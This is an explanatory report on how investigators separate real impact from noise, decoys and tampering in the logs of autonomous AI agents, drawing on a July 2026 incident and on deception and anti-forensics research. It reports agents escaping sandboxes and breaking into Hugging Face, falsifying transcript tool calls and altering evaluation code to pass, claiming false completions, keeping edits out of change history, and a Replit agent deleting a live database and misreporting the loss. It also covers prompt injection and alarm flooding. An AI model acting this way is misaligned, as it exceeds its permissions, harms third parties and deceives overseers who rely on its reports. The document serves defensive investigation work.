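# Telling real impact from noise and decoys in the activity logs of autonomous AI agents

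## What does an agent's log record, and what counts as real impact?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, in a loop, with little or no human direction. The model might run a command, read the output, choose the next command, and continue for hours. Software around the model records each step. People start from these records when they need to find out what the agent did, for example after a test gives an odd result or somebody breaks into a server. One run can produce thousands of actions, and a large group of agents can produce millions. Most of the actions fail, repeat earlier ones or lead nowhere. A few may matter a lot, and an agent may have staged some actions to mislead. Computer forensics has long dealt with this kind of sorting, but agents also leave written reasoning, which ordinary programs never did.

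### What the records contain

The main record of an agent run is its transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a transcript contains: the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, the tool calls, and the tools' outputs. A tool call is one action that the agent requests, such as running a command. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" more broadly, for any record that comes from using an AI system. The paper's list adds timestamps, error codes and, in some set-ups, the file operations and network requests inside the sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent works.

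*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the files of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Gruber and Hilgert ran it on a virtual machine, had it do one thing at a time, and compared the disk before and after. OpenClaw records each tool call in a transcript as two entries. The first has the tool's name, its arguments and a unique identifier; the second repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and a timestamp. For shell commands there may also be an exit code, the number a program returns when it stops (zero normally means success). A separate runtime log records the start and end of each call under the same identifier, so the two records can be checked against each other. This check is possible only for a short time, because OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. The transcript stays on disk under a new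 name even after the user deletes the session.

The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, is less reliable evidence. OpenClaw stores only what the model's provider sends, and Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of Claude and Gemini send a summary of the reasoning and withhold or encrypt the original. Even a full chain of thought doesn't reliably show why a model acted, since models often leave out the cues that shaped their answers.

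All of this comes from the agent's side. A target-side record is a log kept by the system the agent acted on, outside the agent and its machine, such as a web server's access log or a database's audit trail. It contains nothing about the agent's purpose, and often nothing to show that the client was an AI.

Suppose an agent gets stuck on a coding task and asks a company's code server for a new access key. Here is an invented example of how that event might appear in five places.

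| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "The build account may be allowed to make keys. A key would get me past the login." |
| Tool call | 14:02:07, call 0412: ask the code server to create a key for account build-bot |
| Tool output | 14:02:37, call 0412: no reply after 30 seconds; exit code 28; error flag set |
| Agent's closing message | "I could not get access to the code server." |
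| Code server's audit log (target-side) | 14:02:39: key created for account build-bot, valid one year, request from 10.0.4.17 |

The agent honestly reported a failure, because its program stopped waiting two seconds before the slow server finished creating the key. A working key now exists, but nobody who reads only the transcript would look for it. The audit log shows an ordinary key on an ordinary account, with no hint of why anyone wanted it.

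### From intention to harm

Five steps lie between an agent's idea and somebody's loss:

1. **Intention.** The agent forms the aim of getting a key.
2. **Attempt.** It sends the request.
3. **Technical success.** The server accepts the request and carries it out.
4. **Effect on the target.** Something outside the agent's workspace is now different: the company's server has a new key on it.
5. **Harm.** Someone is worse off. An intruder uses the key to copy customer data, or staff lose a weekend replacing every key they have.

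A command can succeed technically but have no lasting effect, as when the agent creates its key on a test server that the company wipes every night. Impact begins at the fourth step and means a lasting change or loss outside the agent's own workspace, such as data read, a credential taken or code altered. It doesn't require the fifth step, so a stolen password counts as impact even if no one has used it yet.

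Security researchers separated actions from their results long before there were AI agents. CTOvision's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* summarizes the taxonomy that Howard and Longstaff published under the same title in 1998: attackers use tools against vulnerabilities to cause an action against a target and so achieve an unauthorized result. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes events from incidents. It defines an event as "any observable occurrence in a network or system", which covers nearly every log line an agent generates. One of the definitions it lists for an incident requires something that actually or imminently jeopardizes information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. This definition is still broader than impact, because an attempted break-in that a firewall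 stops can be an incident even if it changes nothing.

A log line usually proves only one of the five steps because the software writes it at one point in the process. The tool call is evidence of an attempt, and the output is evidence of what came back to the agent, but neither proves what state the world is in afterwards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

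Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this gap in *AGIBenchmark*. They took twelve kinds of task that require the agent to change something, and made the first such operation return an ambiguous status. Fifteen models attempted each task in two versions, one where the operation had taken effect and one where it had not, without being told which. They completed 67 of 180 runs in the first version and 14 of 180 in the second. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply came up, the agent neither successfully checked the state of the system nor successfully retried the operation. About three-quarters of those transcripts therefore lack the follow-up that would most directly show an investigator what happened.

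An agent's own closing message is weaker evidence still. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, found that in 82.1% of failed runs by Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and 70.9% of those by Codex (OpenAI's), the agent ended by claiming it had completed the task. On a set of 23 tasks, a fresh model caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's by looking only at the last camera images in the record, which the agents had already received.

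However, checking only the final state can miss an agent's false reports about its work. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which a tool refused to deliver some audio clips. One agent admitted the error, while the other wrote that it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and made the delivery. The scorer, the automated program that grades an agent's work, gave both full marks because it checked only where the clips ended up. Detecting the false report requires the transcript as well as the outcome.

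### The July 2026 intrusion

The best-documented case in which all this mattered began with an OpenAI test. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well several of its models could break into software, using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents' sandboxes to keep them off the internet, but according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out through flaws in Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages. They then looked for material about the test on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, agents used malicious datasets to get in, ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials and downloaded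 four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own test on 20 July and went public the next day. Hugging Face investigated with outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI with the security firm CrowdStrike. Separately, two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

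In those days, one step repeatedly occurred without the next. According to OpenAI, on 11 July an agent confirmed that text planted in a dataset's description could make a Hugging Face machine execute a command, but the agent did not execute one at that time, so its working method had no effect yet. Many agents already had the correct hidden string, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, and broke into Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the intrusion had a large effect but did not improve their scores. An investigator who measured impact by whether the agents got what they wanted would have classed the whole episode as a failure.

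Sometimes the impact shows only when many log lines are read together. On 4 July, before the intrusion, the volume of agent activity took Artifactory out of service. Each request in such a flood can look harmless, or like one more failed attempt.

Hugging Face took longer to establish harm than access. On 16 July it knew that the intruder had reached internal datasets and several credentials, but it was still working out whether the intrusion had touched partner or customer data. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the summary of Hugging Face's later technical timeline. According to that summary, the customer content accessed amounted to five datasets, whose names and files all suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test. Judging what that means for the customers requires knowing what was in the datasets and who else could now obtain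 it, which an access log does not record.

### Noise, decoys and tampering

Noise is logged activity that has no impact and isn't meant to mislead, such as failures, retries and duplicates. The remedy is filtering. Dubois and colleagues describe the simplest kind, which searches for standard messages such as "command not found" or "permission denied" and isolates the lines that contain them. Such filters take little compute, but they can miss or discard relevant lines. When the same researchers searched transcripts of hacking tests for refusals, using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few but missed others that the models had phrased differently. A filter that dropped every call with an error flag would also drop the invented request for a key, which is the only line in that log worth keeping.

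A decoy is an action taken, or a trace left, to draw attention away from what matters. For example, before asking for its key, the agent might send two hundred wrong passwords to the company's mail server so that the security staff look there. Each failed login looks the same in the log as one from an agent that is merely guessing passwords. Someone who only wants to find the key can ignore both kinds. But the difference matters to anyone who has to decide what kind of agent this is and whether it will mislead people again. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence of intent, such as what the agent wrote beforehand, whether the logins could have served its task, how they were timed against the request for the key, and whether the agent had reason to think someone was watching. Gruber and Hilgert consider intent one of the hard parts of reconstructing an agent's behaviour, because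 so much of the reasoning is missing or survives only as a summary. A decoy can also do damage itself, for instance if the two hundred logins lock employees out of their mail.

Tampering means changing, deleting or forging the record itself. It differs from a decoy, which leaves the log accurate because the agent really did send those passwords. Filtering a forged log still produces a timeline of events that did not happen, and careful thought about motives will not repair it either. The remedy is to check the record's integrity. Gruber and Hilgert give one such check for OpenClaw. If a tool call appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript, that suggests someone has edited the transcript. However, both files sit on the machine where the agent runs, so an agent with enough access could alter both. Corroboration is stronger because it compares the logged event with a record that the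 same actor could not have altered. It is needed in practice, since METR found that some agents in the July incident had falsified tool calls in their own transcripts to deceive the scorer.

The word "decoy" first appeared in the public account of that incident in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company had run analysis agents, which are AI agents that investigators use to read and classify logs, over more than 17,000 recorded events. It said this let it reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and "separate genuine impact from decoy activity". The notice gives no example or count of decoys, and it does not explain how the analysis distinguished a decoy from an attempt that simply failed. When Hugging Face wrote the notice, it did not yet know which model was behind the attack and did not have OpenAI's transcripts or the reasoning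 in them. "Decoy activity" may mean deliberate diversions, or it may be a loose name for the many actions that achieved nothing.

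## Why does so much of what agents do have no effect?

Trying something takes an agent very little effort, so it tries many things that a person would have ruled out beforehand. It calls tools incorrectly, repeats requests, redoes work that another agent has finished and searches where there is nothing to find. Most of the resulting log lines record actions that had no effect, but a few that look like noise record actions that did. An investigator therefore needs to know how each kind of noise arises before discarding any of it.

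### Failures and retries

Many failures have little to do with how hard the task is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%, so part of the problem was the set-up rather than the model. A tool-use error might appear in the log as a badly formed command followed by an error message, with no change outside the sandbox.

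A failed task can still do damage, but a pass/fail score doesn't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch, a line of work in a code repository.

Agents often respond to an error by trying again. METR found that when Hugging Face locked the July intruders out, one agent took the error code to mean the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. An agent that believes this may keep sending requests that cannot succeed. Retries can also have effects, such as charging a customer again when the first payment went through and only the confirmation got lost.

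Retries multiply the alerts that security staff have to read. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the rules that security teams use to detect network attacks, found that rules cause significantly more work if they don't limit repeated alerts or don't separate successful malicious actions from failed ones.

### Duplicated work and aimless searching

In the July test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time, and some of them had identical tasks. One agent that had taken on coordinating others complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents invented signals such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, but these did not always work.

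A raw count of entries on the message board would greatly overstate how much the agents communicated. Agents posted by creating entries in Artifactory's cache, and METR worked from a copy of the relevant part, which had about 20 million entries. Only 1.2 million began with the prefix that agents used for messages. Those came down to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, because the agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The other 18.8 million entries did not look like communication. Based on a random sample, METR believes that over 90% of them came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Researchers could therefore exclude them when studying how the agents cooperated, but not when studying how widely they cheated.

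A duplicate can also matter more than the original. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the trick and posted its version on the board, and hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. A filter that kept only the first instance of each action would have removed the second agent's post, which set off the rush.

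Much of the searching came from tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. An agent stuck on one of these has no productive next step, so it searches widely. The coordinating agent had others search Hugging Face's internal network for a link to the test's own servers, even though it had written that a link was unlikely. They found none, but Hugging Face still had intruders mapping its network.

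### Alarms set off by accident

The flood of agent traffic that took Artifactory down on 4 July was apparently an accident, but it triggered a security investigation the next day. OpenAI told METR that it paused some evaluations while it dealt with a flaw through which agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. It would have been a mistake to close the case once the traffic was explained, because the outage had led staff to a serious problem.

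The response also destroyed some evidence. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the messages agents had left on an earlier board.

### Attempts against successes

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents do something harmful by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as an email or a file. The competition covered 41 scenarios and 13 models, most of them current in late 2025. Excluding exact duplicates, participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model's rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, so successes grew in proportion to attempts.

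To count as a success, an attack usually had to pass two checks. A program looked for the harmful action among the agent's tool calls, and a separate judge scored the agent's final answer, which had to look normal and give no sign of the hidden instructions or the action. As a result, some attacks recorded as failures still had an effect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program found the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about 53% of those cases also passed the check on the final answer, and the rest were recorded as failures.

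The organisers also judged only the 67,634 attempts that participants chose to submit, and counted the rest as unsuccessful. But participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

### What agents report about themselves

Someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of those 8,648 successes. Agents also make the opposite mistake and report effects that never happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic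 estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check its results before they could use them. Claude also kept the written record of the attack, including lists of the credentials it had collected, so an investigator who counted stolen credentials from those files alone could easily overcount. Live Science quotes outside experts who doubt that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic suggests, though one of them found it believable that the attackers had to correct Claude's false findings.

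Agents sometimes overstate the damage they have done. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the company Replit when it deleted a live database, despite a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent admitted what it had done. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked.

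Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known about the recovery options. Either way, its confession was right about the loss but wrong that it was permanent, as trying the rollback showed. People tend to believe an admission that counts against the speaker, and an investigator who believed this one would have recorded a permanent loss.

Even test results can be misleading evidence of success. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done. They also cite a finding about SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems, that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass its tests, so those solutions would never become part of the software.

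### The base-rate problem

In a log like this, where so few actions matter, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 100,000 actions matter, and a detector, such as a list of search terms or an AI classifier, catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These rates are assumed, and a real detector's would need to be measured.) On average, it flags 47.5 of the actions that matter and about 1,000 of the 99,950 that don't, so under 5% of its roughly 1,047 alerts are correct.

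The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. The base rate is the share of all actions that matter, here 0.05%.

Share of alerts that are real = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

A detector that caught all 50 would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 4.5% to 4.8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 2,100.

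Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would still be real. But if the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson expected staff to ignore the alarms long before that point. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, since nobody had yet tested it with intrusion alarms.

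Real alerts can be worse than the example. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed 115 million network alerts, dating from 2018 to 2022, from the security team of a US supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were correct alerts about activity with a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program kept on purpose. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so they will differ elsewhere.

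Someone investigating a known intrusion starts from a better position than a team watching a whole network, since even the example's rate of 50 in 100,000 is 25 times Axelsson's base rate. But the investigator has the harder task of working out which actions succeeded. Nearly every action in an intruder's log may be hostile, and a detector built to recognise hostile activity does not show which ones succeeded.

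### Grouping actions and combining signals

Investigators can cut the number of alerts by grouping related actions and judging each group as a whole. They can also require two independent signals before raising an alert. The table shows both methods applied to the same log. Its figures are averages, calculated on the assumption that each detector has the same error rates for groups as for single actions.

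| Method | Alerts | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, single actions | 1,047 | 47.5 | 4.5% |
| One detector, groups of ten, important actions packed into 5 groups | 105 | 4.75 | 4.5% |
| One detector, groups of ten, important actions spread over 50 groups | 147 | 47.5 | 32% |
| Two independent detectors, single actions | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Two independent detectors, groups of ten, important actions packed into 5 groups | 5.5 | 4.5 | 82% |

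Grouping log entries always reduces the reading here, but it raises the share of alerts that are real only if the important actions are spread across groups. If they are clustered in the same groups, the numbers of important and unimportant items fall by the same factor, so the base rate doesn't change. Missing a group is also worse than missing a single entry, because one group can contain ten important actions.

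The benefit of grouping depends on judging each group as a whole. If the detector still looks at single actions and flags any group that contains an alarm, each harmless group has ten chances to be flagged. About 956 of them would be, leaving the investigator with nearly as many false alarms as before. Real logs reduce this problem somewhat, because harmless actions often repeat and a single group can contain hundreds of identical false alarms. Hugging Face sorted the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered from the July intrusion into about 6,280 clusters.

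Requiring two signals helps far more, because a false alarm now occurs only when both detectors wrongly flag the same action. False alarms fall from about 1,000 to 10, but the detectors together miss about five important actions instead of two or three.

This depends on the detectors making different mistakes. If the second one also flagged 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 300 would remain and only 13% of alerts would be real. Two searches of the same transcript are likely to share false alarms like this. Pairing an agent's transcript with the target's own log works better because they come from different machines.

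Requiring both the transcript and the target's own records to show success can discard the most important event. That rule would have dropped the invented request for a key, because only the code server's log showed that it had worked. Agreement between the two is a sensible way to decide what to read first, but a change in the target's records is worth checking even when the transcript doesn't support it.

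Some evidence suggests that combining signals works in practice. Roelofs et al. (2024) merged weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model detected all 592 attacks in the evaluation with only two false positives. That is far better than the table suggests, but merging alerts cannot detect an attack that produced no alerts.

The number of misses an investigator can accept depends on the event. For something as rare and damaging as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping misses to a minimum, because a person can easily check the few cases that the detector flags. That works if the detector rarely mistakes anything else for a deletion. In the example above, the important actions are also rare, but a person would have to read a thousand alerts to check them.

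Teams with too many alerts often add exclusions to a rule for whatever keeps triggering it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that sorting alerts leaves the rule unchanged, while an exclusion narrows it permanently. If an agent later does something harmful within the excluded area, that rule will not trigger.

Missed attacks were a serious problem at the supercomputing centre as well. Yang and colleagues had detailed reports on 11 successful attacks from the years their alerts covered, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of them. In another case, from November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a badly configured database and downloaded three files to it within two minutes. The published timeline shows no alert for either step, but it shows 1,069 alerts for the captured server's later attempts to log in to other machines.

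## What does research on deception and anti-forensics say about false trails?

The 1,069 alerts at the supercomputing centre drew attention to the attacker's later moves and away from the break-in, probably by accident. A false trail misdirects investigators on purpose. Long before there were AI agents, writers on war and espionage had developed a theory of deception, and computer scientists were studying anti-forensics, the methods people use to frustrate a digital investigation.

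### Hiding and showing

In *Cheating and Deception*, Bell and Whaley (1982) define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality". J. Bowyer Bell wrote about insurgencies, and Barton Whaley wrote about surprise and deception in war. They say that only magicians had tried to develop a theory of deception before them. Practitioners still use their theory. For example, Pappa and Dirie (2025) start from it in a paper presented at a cyber warfare conference.

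According to the theory, every deception hides something real, and some also show something false. Hiding and showing each come in three kinds.

| Kind | What it does | Example from Bell and Whaley |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Blends the real thing into its background | A Soviet submarine sails to Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, whose noise covers its own |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Gives the real thing a different appearance | A warship carries a fake deckhouse and lifeboats so that it looks like a small freighter |
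| Dazzling (hiding) | Confuses an observer who already knows the thing is there | In 1944 General Patton's staff send movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of them real |
| Mimicking (showing) | Copies features of something real | German troops at Liège in 1914 wear the badges of five corps, so that 20,000 men pass for 150,000 |
| Inventing (showing) | Creates a false thing | An anglerfish dangles a lure that looks like a small swimming fish |
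| Decoying (showing) | Leads a pursuer away from something already found | A bird flutters off as if crippled, and the predator follows it away from the nest |

An investigator has to search differently for each kind of deception. A masked action looks ordinary, so a search for strange entries will miss it. With dazzling, the investigator knows that something happened but has too many candidates for what it was. Bell and Whaley use "decoying" more narrowly than investigators use "decoy". In their example, a bird leads away a predator that already knows about the nest. If an agent sends two hundred wrong passwords to a mail server before anyone has noticed the agent, they would probably call that mimicking, since it imitates an ordinary password-guessing attack.

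Some deception researchers argue that a trick can work more than once, contrary to common belief. In 1864 General Sherman's enemies knew he had to follow a single railway line to Atlanta, but he could attack to the left or the right of it, and he surprised them in every engagement but one. Similarly, an investigator who knows that an agent uses decoys still has to work out which of two suspicious actions is the decoy.

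Bell and Whaley also quote the Renaissance statesman Francesco Guicciardini, who advised being frank as a rule and deceiving only in rare, important matters, because people believe a man with a reputation for honesty. Spot checks on a log are vulnerable to the same tactic. If one entry in 10,000 is false, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of missing it and making the whole log look trustworthy.

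### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

A deceiver needs to do less when the record is already confusing. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. Her answer, as summarised in History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, was that analysts failed to pick out the signals that mattered from a mass of incomplete and conflicting data, which she called noise. Some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had also made the United States less alert, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win.

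Noise in this sense can include correct reports as well as failures and duplicates. A report that Japan might attack the Philippines was noise to anyone trying to protect Pearl Harbor, even though Japan did attack the Philippines within hours of attacking Pearl Harbor. Japan's navy also used deception. The strike force kept radio silence (masking) while other stations sent false traffic to suggest that the carriers were still near home (mimicking).

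*Pearl Harbor* also stresses that signals look much clearer once people know the outcome. Someone who reads an agent's log after a break-in has this advantage, but it can mislead them. An investigator who already has a theory can find one tidy story in a log that supports several, and a forger may have planted that story.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* revisits Pearl Harbor using probabilities. An analyst updates the probability of each scenario as signals arrive, and must decide whether to raise the alarm or wait for more information. The method has to account for whether the signals are independent or correlated. Five reports that repeat one informant provide little more evidence than one report, and the same is true of five logs that depend on one machine.

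### Classifications of anti-forensics

Harris (2006) proposed a general framework for anti-forensics because the field lacked one. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026) list its four classes in *SoK*: destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its sources so that it never exists, and counterfeiting it. Harris defines anti-forensics as any attempt to make evidence less available or less useful to an investigation. Because the definition requires an attempt, an agent that deletes an old log to free disk space has destroyed evidence but has not practised anti-forensics unless it meant to obstruct an investigation.

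*Anti-Forensics* (Garfinkel, 2007) lists four goals a forger may have, taken from earlier work by Liu and Brown: avoid detection, disrupt the collection of information, take up more of the examiner's time, and cast doubt on the examiner's report or testimony. A forger can achieve the last two without convincing anyone of a particular false story. Garfinkel calls material that wastes time and hides information "chaff."

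One of Garfinkel's examples resembles a decoy in a log. The encryption program TrueCrypt let users hide one encrypted store of files inside another. A user under interrogation could give up the password to the outer store and hope that the interrogators would stop there. For this to work, the outer store had to hold material that was not very sensitive but interesting enough that they wouldn't keep looking.

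Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), in *Anti-forensics*, collected 308 tools and sorted them using an extended version of Rogers's 2006 scheme. Of these, 153 hide data, 113 wipe it, 38 obscure a trail and 4 attack forensic tools and processes. File-sharing programs make up 33 of the 38 that obscure a trail. Only three of the 308 tools fabricate data or misdirect an investigator.

Schneider and colleagues reviewed 123 research papers and found that falsification or manipulation was the most common subject, with 42 papers, compared with 29 on hiding data and 19 on wiping it. Some papers covered more than one subject. Two of the papers examined how people could manufacture digital evidence for a false alibi, including how to automate the process.

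Part of the difference comes from how Conlan and colleagues searched, since they mostly looked for the best and most popular tools. Companies sell encryption and file wiping because many people want them for ordinary privacy. Another likely reason is that a wiping program can work the same way on every disk, while a false story has to fit the case. AI agents weaken this obstacle because a language model can write a story for a particular case as easily as it writes anything else, so the shortage of forgery tools in 2016 offers little reassurance now.

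Schneider and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2024 and found no anti-forensics papers on the investigation of AI systems. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the older classes for investigations in which an AI model reads the evidence. Its five techniques are destruction, hiding, obstruction (the investigator finds the evidence but cannot process all of it), modification, and injection (something in the evidence takes control of the reader, such as an instruction that the model obeys). The same trace can fall into different classes for different readers. For example, white text on a white page is hiding when a person reads the evidence, but may be injection when a model does.

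In this scheme, modification includes putting genuine evidence in a misleading context, such as planting a real receipt to support a false alibi. Many decoys in agent logs would count as modification, including the two hundred wrong passwords.

### Where agents fit

The closest known agent cases fit these classes unevenly.

| Class | Closest agent case | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying evidence | Replit's agent deleted a live database | Poorly: nothing suggests that it wanted to remove evidence |
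| Hiding evidence | In July 2026, agents exchanged messages through a software cache that held about 20 million entries | Partly: the other entries masked the messages, but the agents may simply have used the only channel they had |
| Preventing evidence | Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview kept unauthorised edits out of a project's change history | Well |
| Counterfeiting evidence | METR found that agents had falsified tool calls in their transcripts | Well, though the intended victim was the scorer |
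| Attacking the examiner's tools | Agents changed evaluation code so that it always reported success | Partly: the code graded their work and was not a forensic tool |

No public case shows an agent deciding on its own to flood a detector with false alarms, lead investigators away from something they had found, frame another party for an intrusion, or plant instructions for the AI that would read its logs. Hugging Face's unexplained "decoy activity" might be an example of leading investigators away. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that agents don't do these things, because investigators have seldom had both an agent's transcript and its target's records. Human attackers have framed others and flooded detectors.

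### A false flag at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It knocked out Wi-Fi and the official website, and some spectators could not print their tickets. The security firm Cisco Talos named it Olympic Destroyer. Over the next few weeks, analysts found that it resembled tools used by Lazarus, a North Korean group, tools used by groups linked with China, and NotPetya, malware that the US and British governments blamed on Russia. Talos warned that shared code was poor evidence of who was responsible.

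The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a small block of data to each program they build, listing the tool versions used. The security firm Kaspersky found that this block in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the one in a Lazarus program and matched no other file in its collection. But the attackers' methods did not look like those of Lazarus, so Kaspersky compared the block with the rest of Olympic Destroyer. The block listed tools from the late 1990s, while the code referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, which showed that someone had copied the block from the Lazarus program.

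Bell and Whaley would call this mimicking, and Harris would call it counterfeiting. The forgers copied one identifying feature perfectly, but the rest of the program didn't match it. An analyst who looked only for matching features would have found strong evidence for the wrong conclusion.

Exposing the forgery did not show who had made it. In principle, Lazarus could have planted a clumsy imitation of itself to make the evidence against it look false. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one, and said the malware's makers had imitated Lazarus's code. The false flag eventually failed, but analysts took about a month to publicly discredit the main clue.

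### Flooding the alarms

A flood of false alarms can hide a real attack even if nobody believes a particular false story. In 2001 a program called Stick demonstrated this against intrusion detectors such as Snort, which compare network traffic with descriptions of known attacks. Stick generated harmless traffic that matched those descriptions, so the detector raised alarms about attacks that were not happening, and staff had to find any real attack among the false alarms.

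In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 47.5 of the detector's 1,047 alerts are real. Suppose the intruder adds 10,000 harmless actions designed to set it off. The detector now raises about 11,047 alerts, and the share that are real falls from 4.5% to 0.4%. It still catches everything it caught before, but at one minute per alert, reading them all takes about 184 hours instead of 17.

Snort's developers responded by making it track connections between machines, so that it could ignore traffic that did not belong to one. This is a simple kind of corroboration, because an isolated message no longer raises an alarm unless the target has replied. To flood the detector after that, an attacker had to establish real connections, which takes more work and usually reveals a working return address.

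Grouping similar alerts is another defence. If the 10,000 false alarms are nearly identical, an investigator can dismiss them as a few large groups. The staff will notice a flood of alarms and know that something is going on. Flooding therefore belongs with dazzling, because it suits an intruder who expects discovery anyway.

### Why a consistent false trail is costly

Even removing evidence is hard. Garfinkel notes that overwriting data is easy but deciding which data to overwrite is difficult. Wiping everything attracts attention, and wiping selectively tends to leave some evidence behind. Geiger (2005) reviewed six commercial programs for erasing records of computer use and found shortcomings that could let an examiner recover significant evidence. Each program also left a distinctive fingerprint that could identify it.

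Inventing an event takes more work, because a real event leaves traces in several places. To look real, a forged login needs a matching network connection, an entry on the login server and plausible activity afterwards, all with consistent times. The forger has to get all of these right, because an investigator can expose the forgery by finding one mistake.

Suppose that each record an investigator checks has a probability q of exposing the forgery, independently of the others. The forgery survives one check with probability 1 − q and survives k checks with probability:

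(1 − q)^k

If q is 0.3 and there are five records, the chance of survival is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The table gives the chance for other values of q and other numbers of records.

| Records checked | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 3% |
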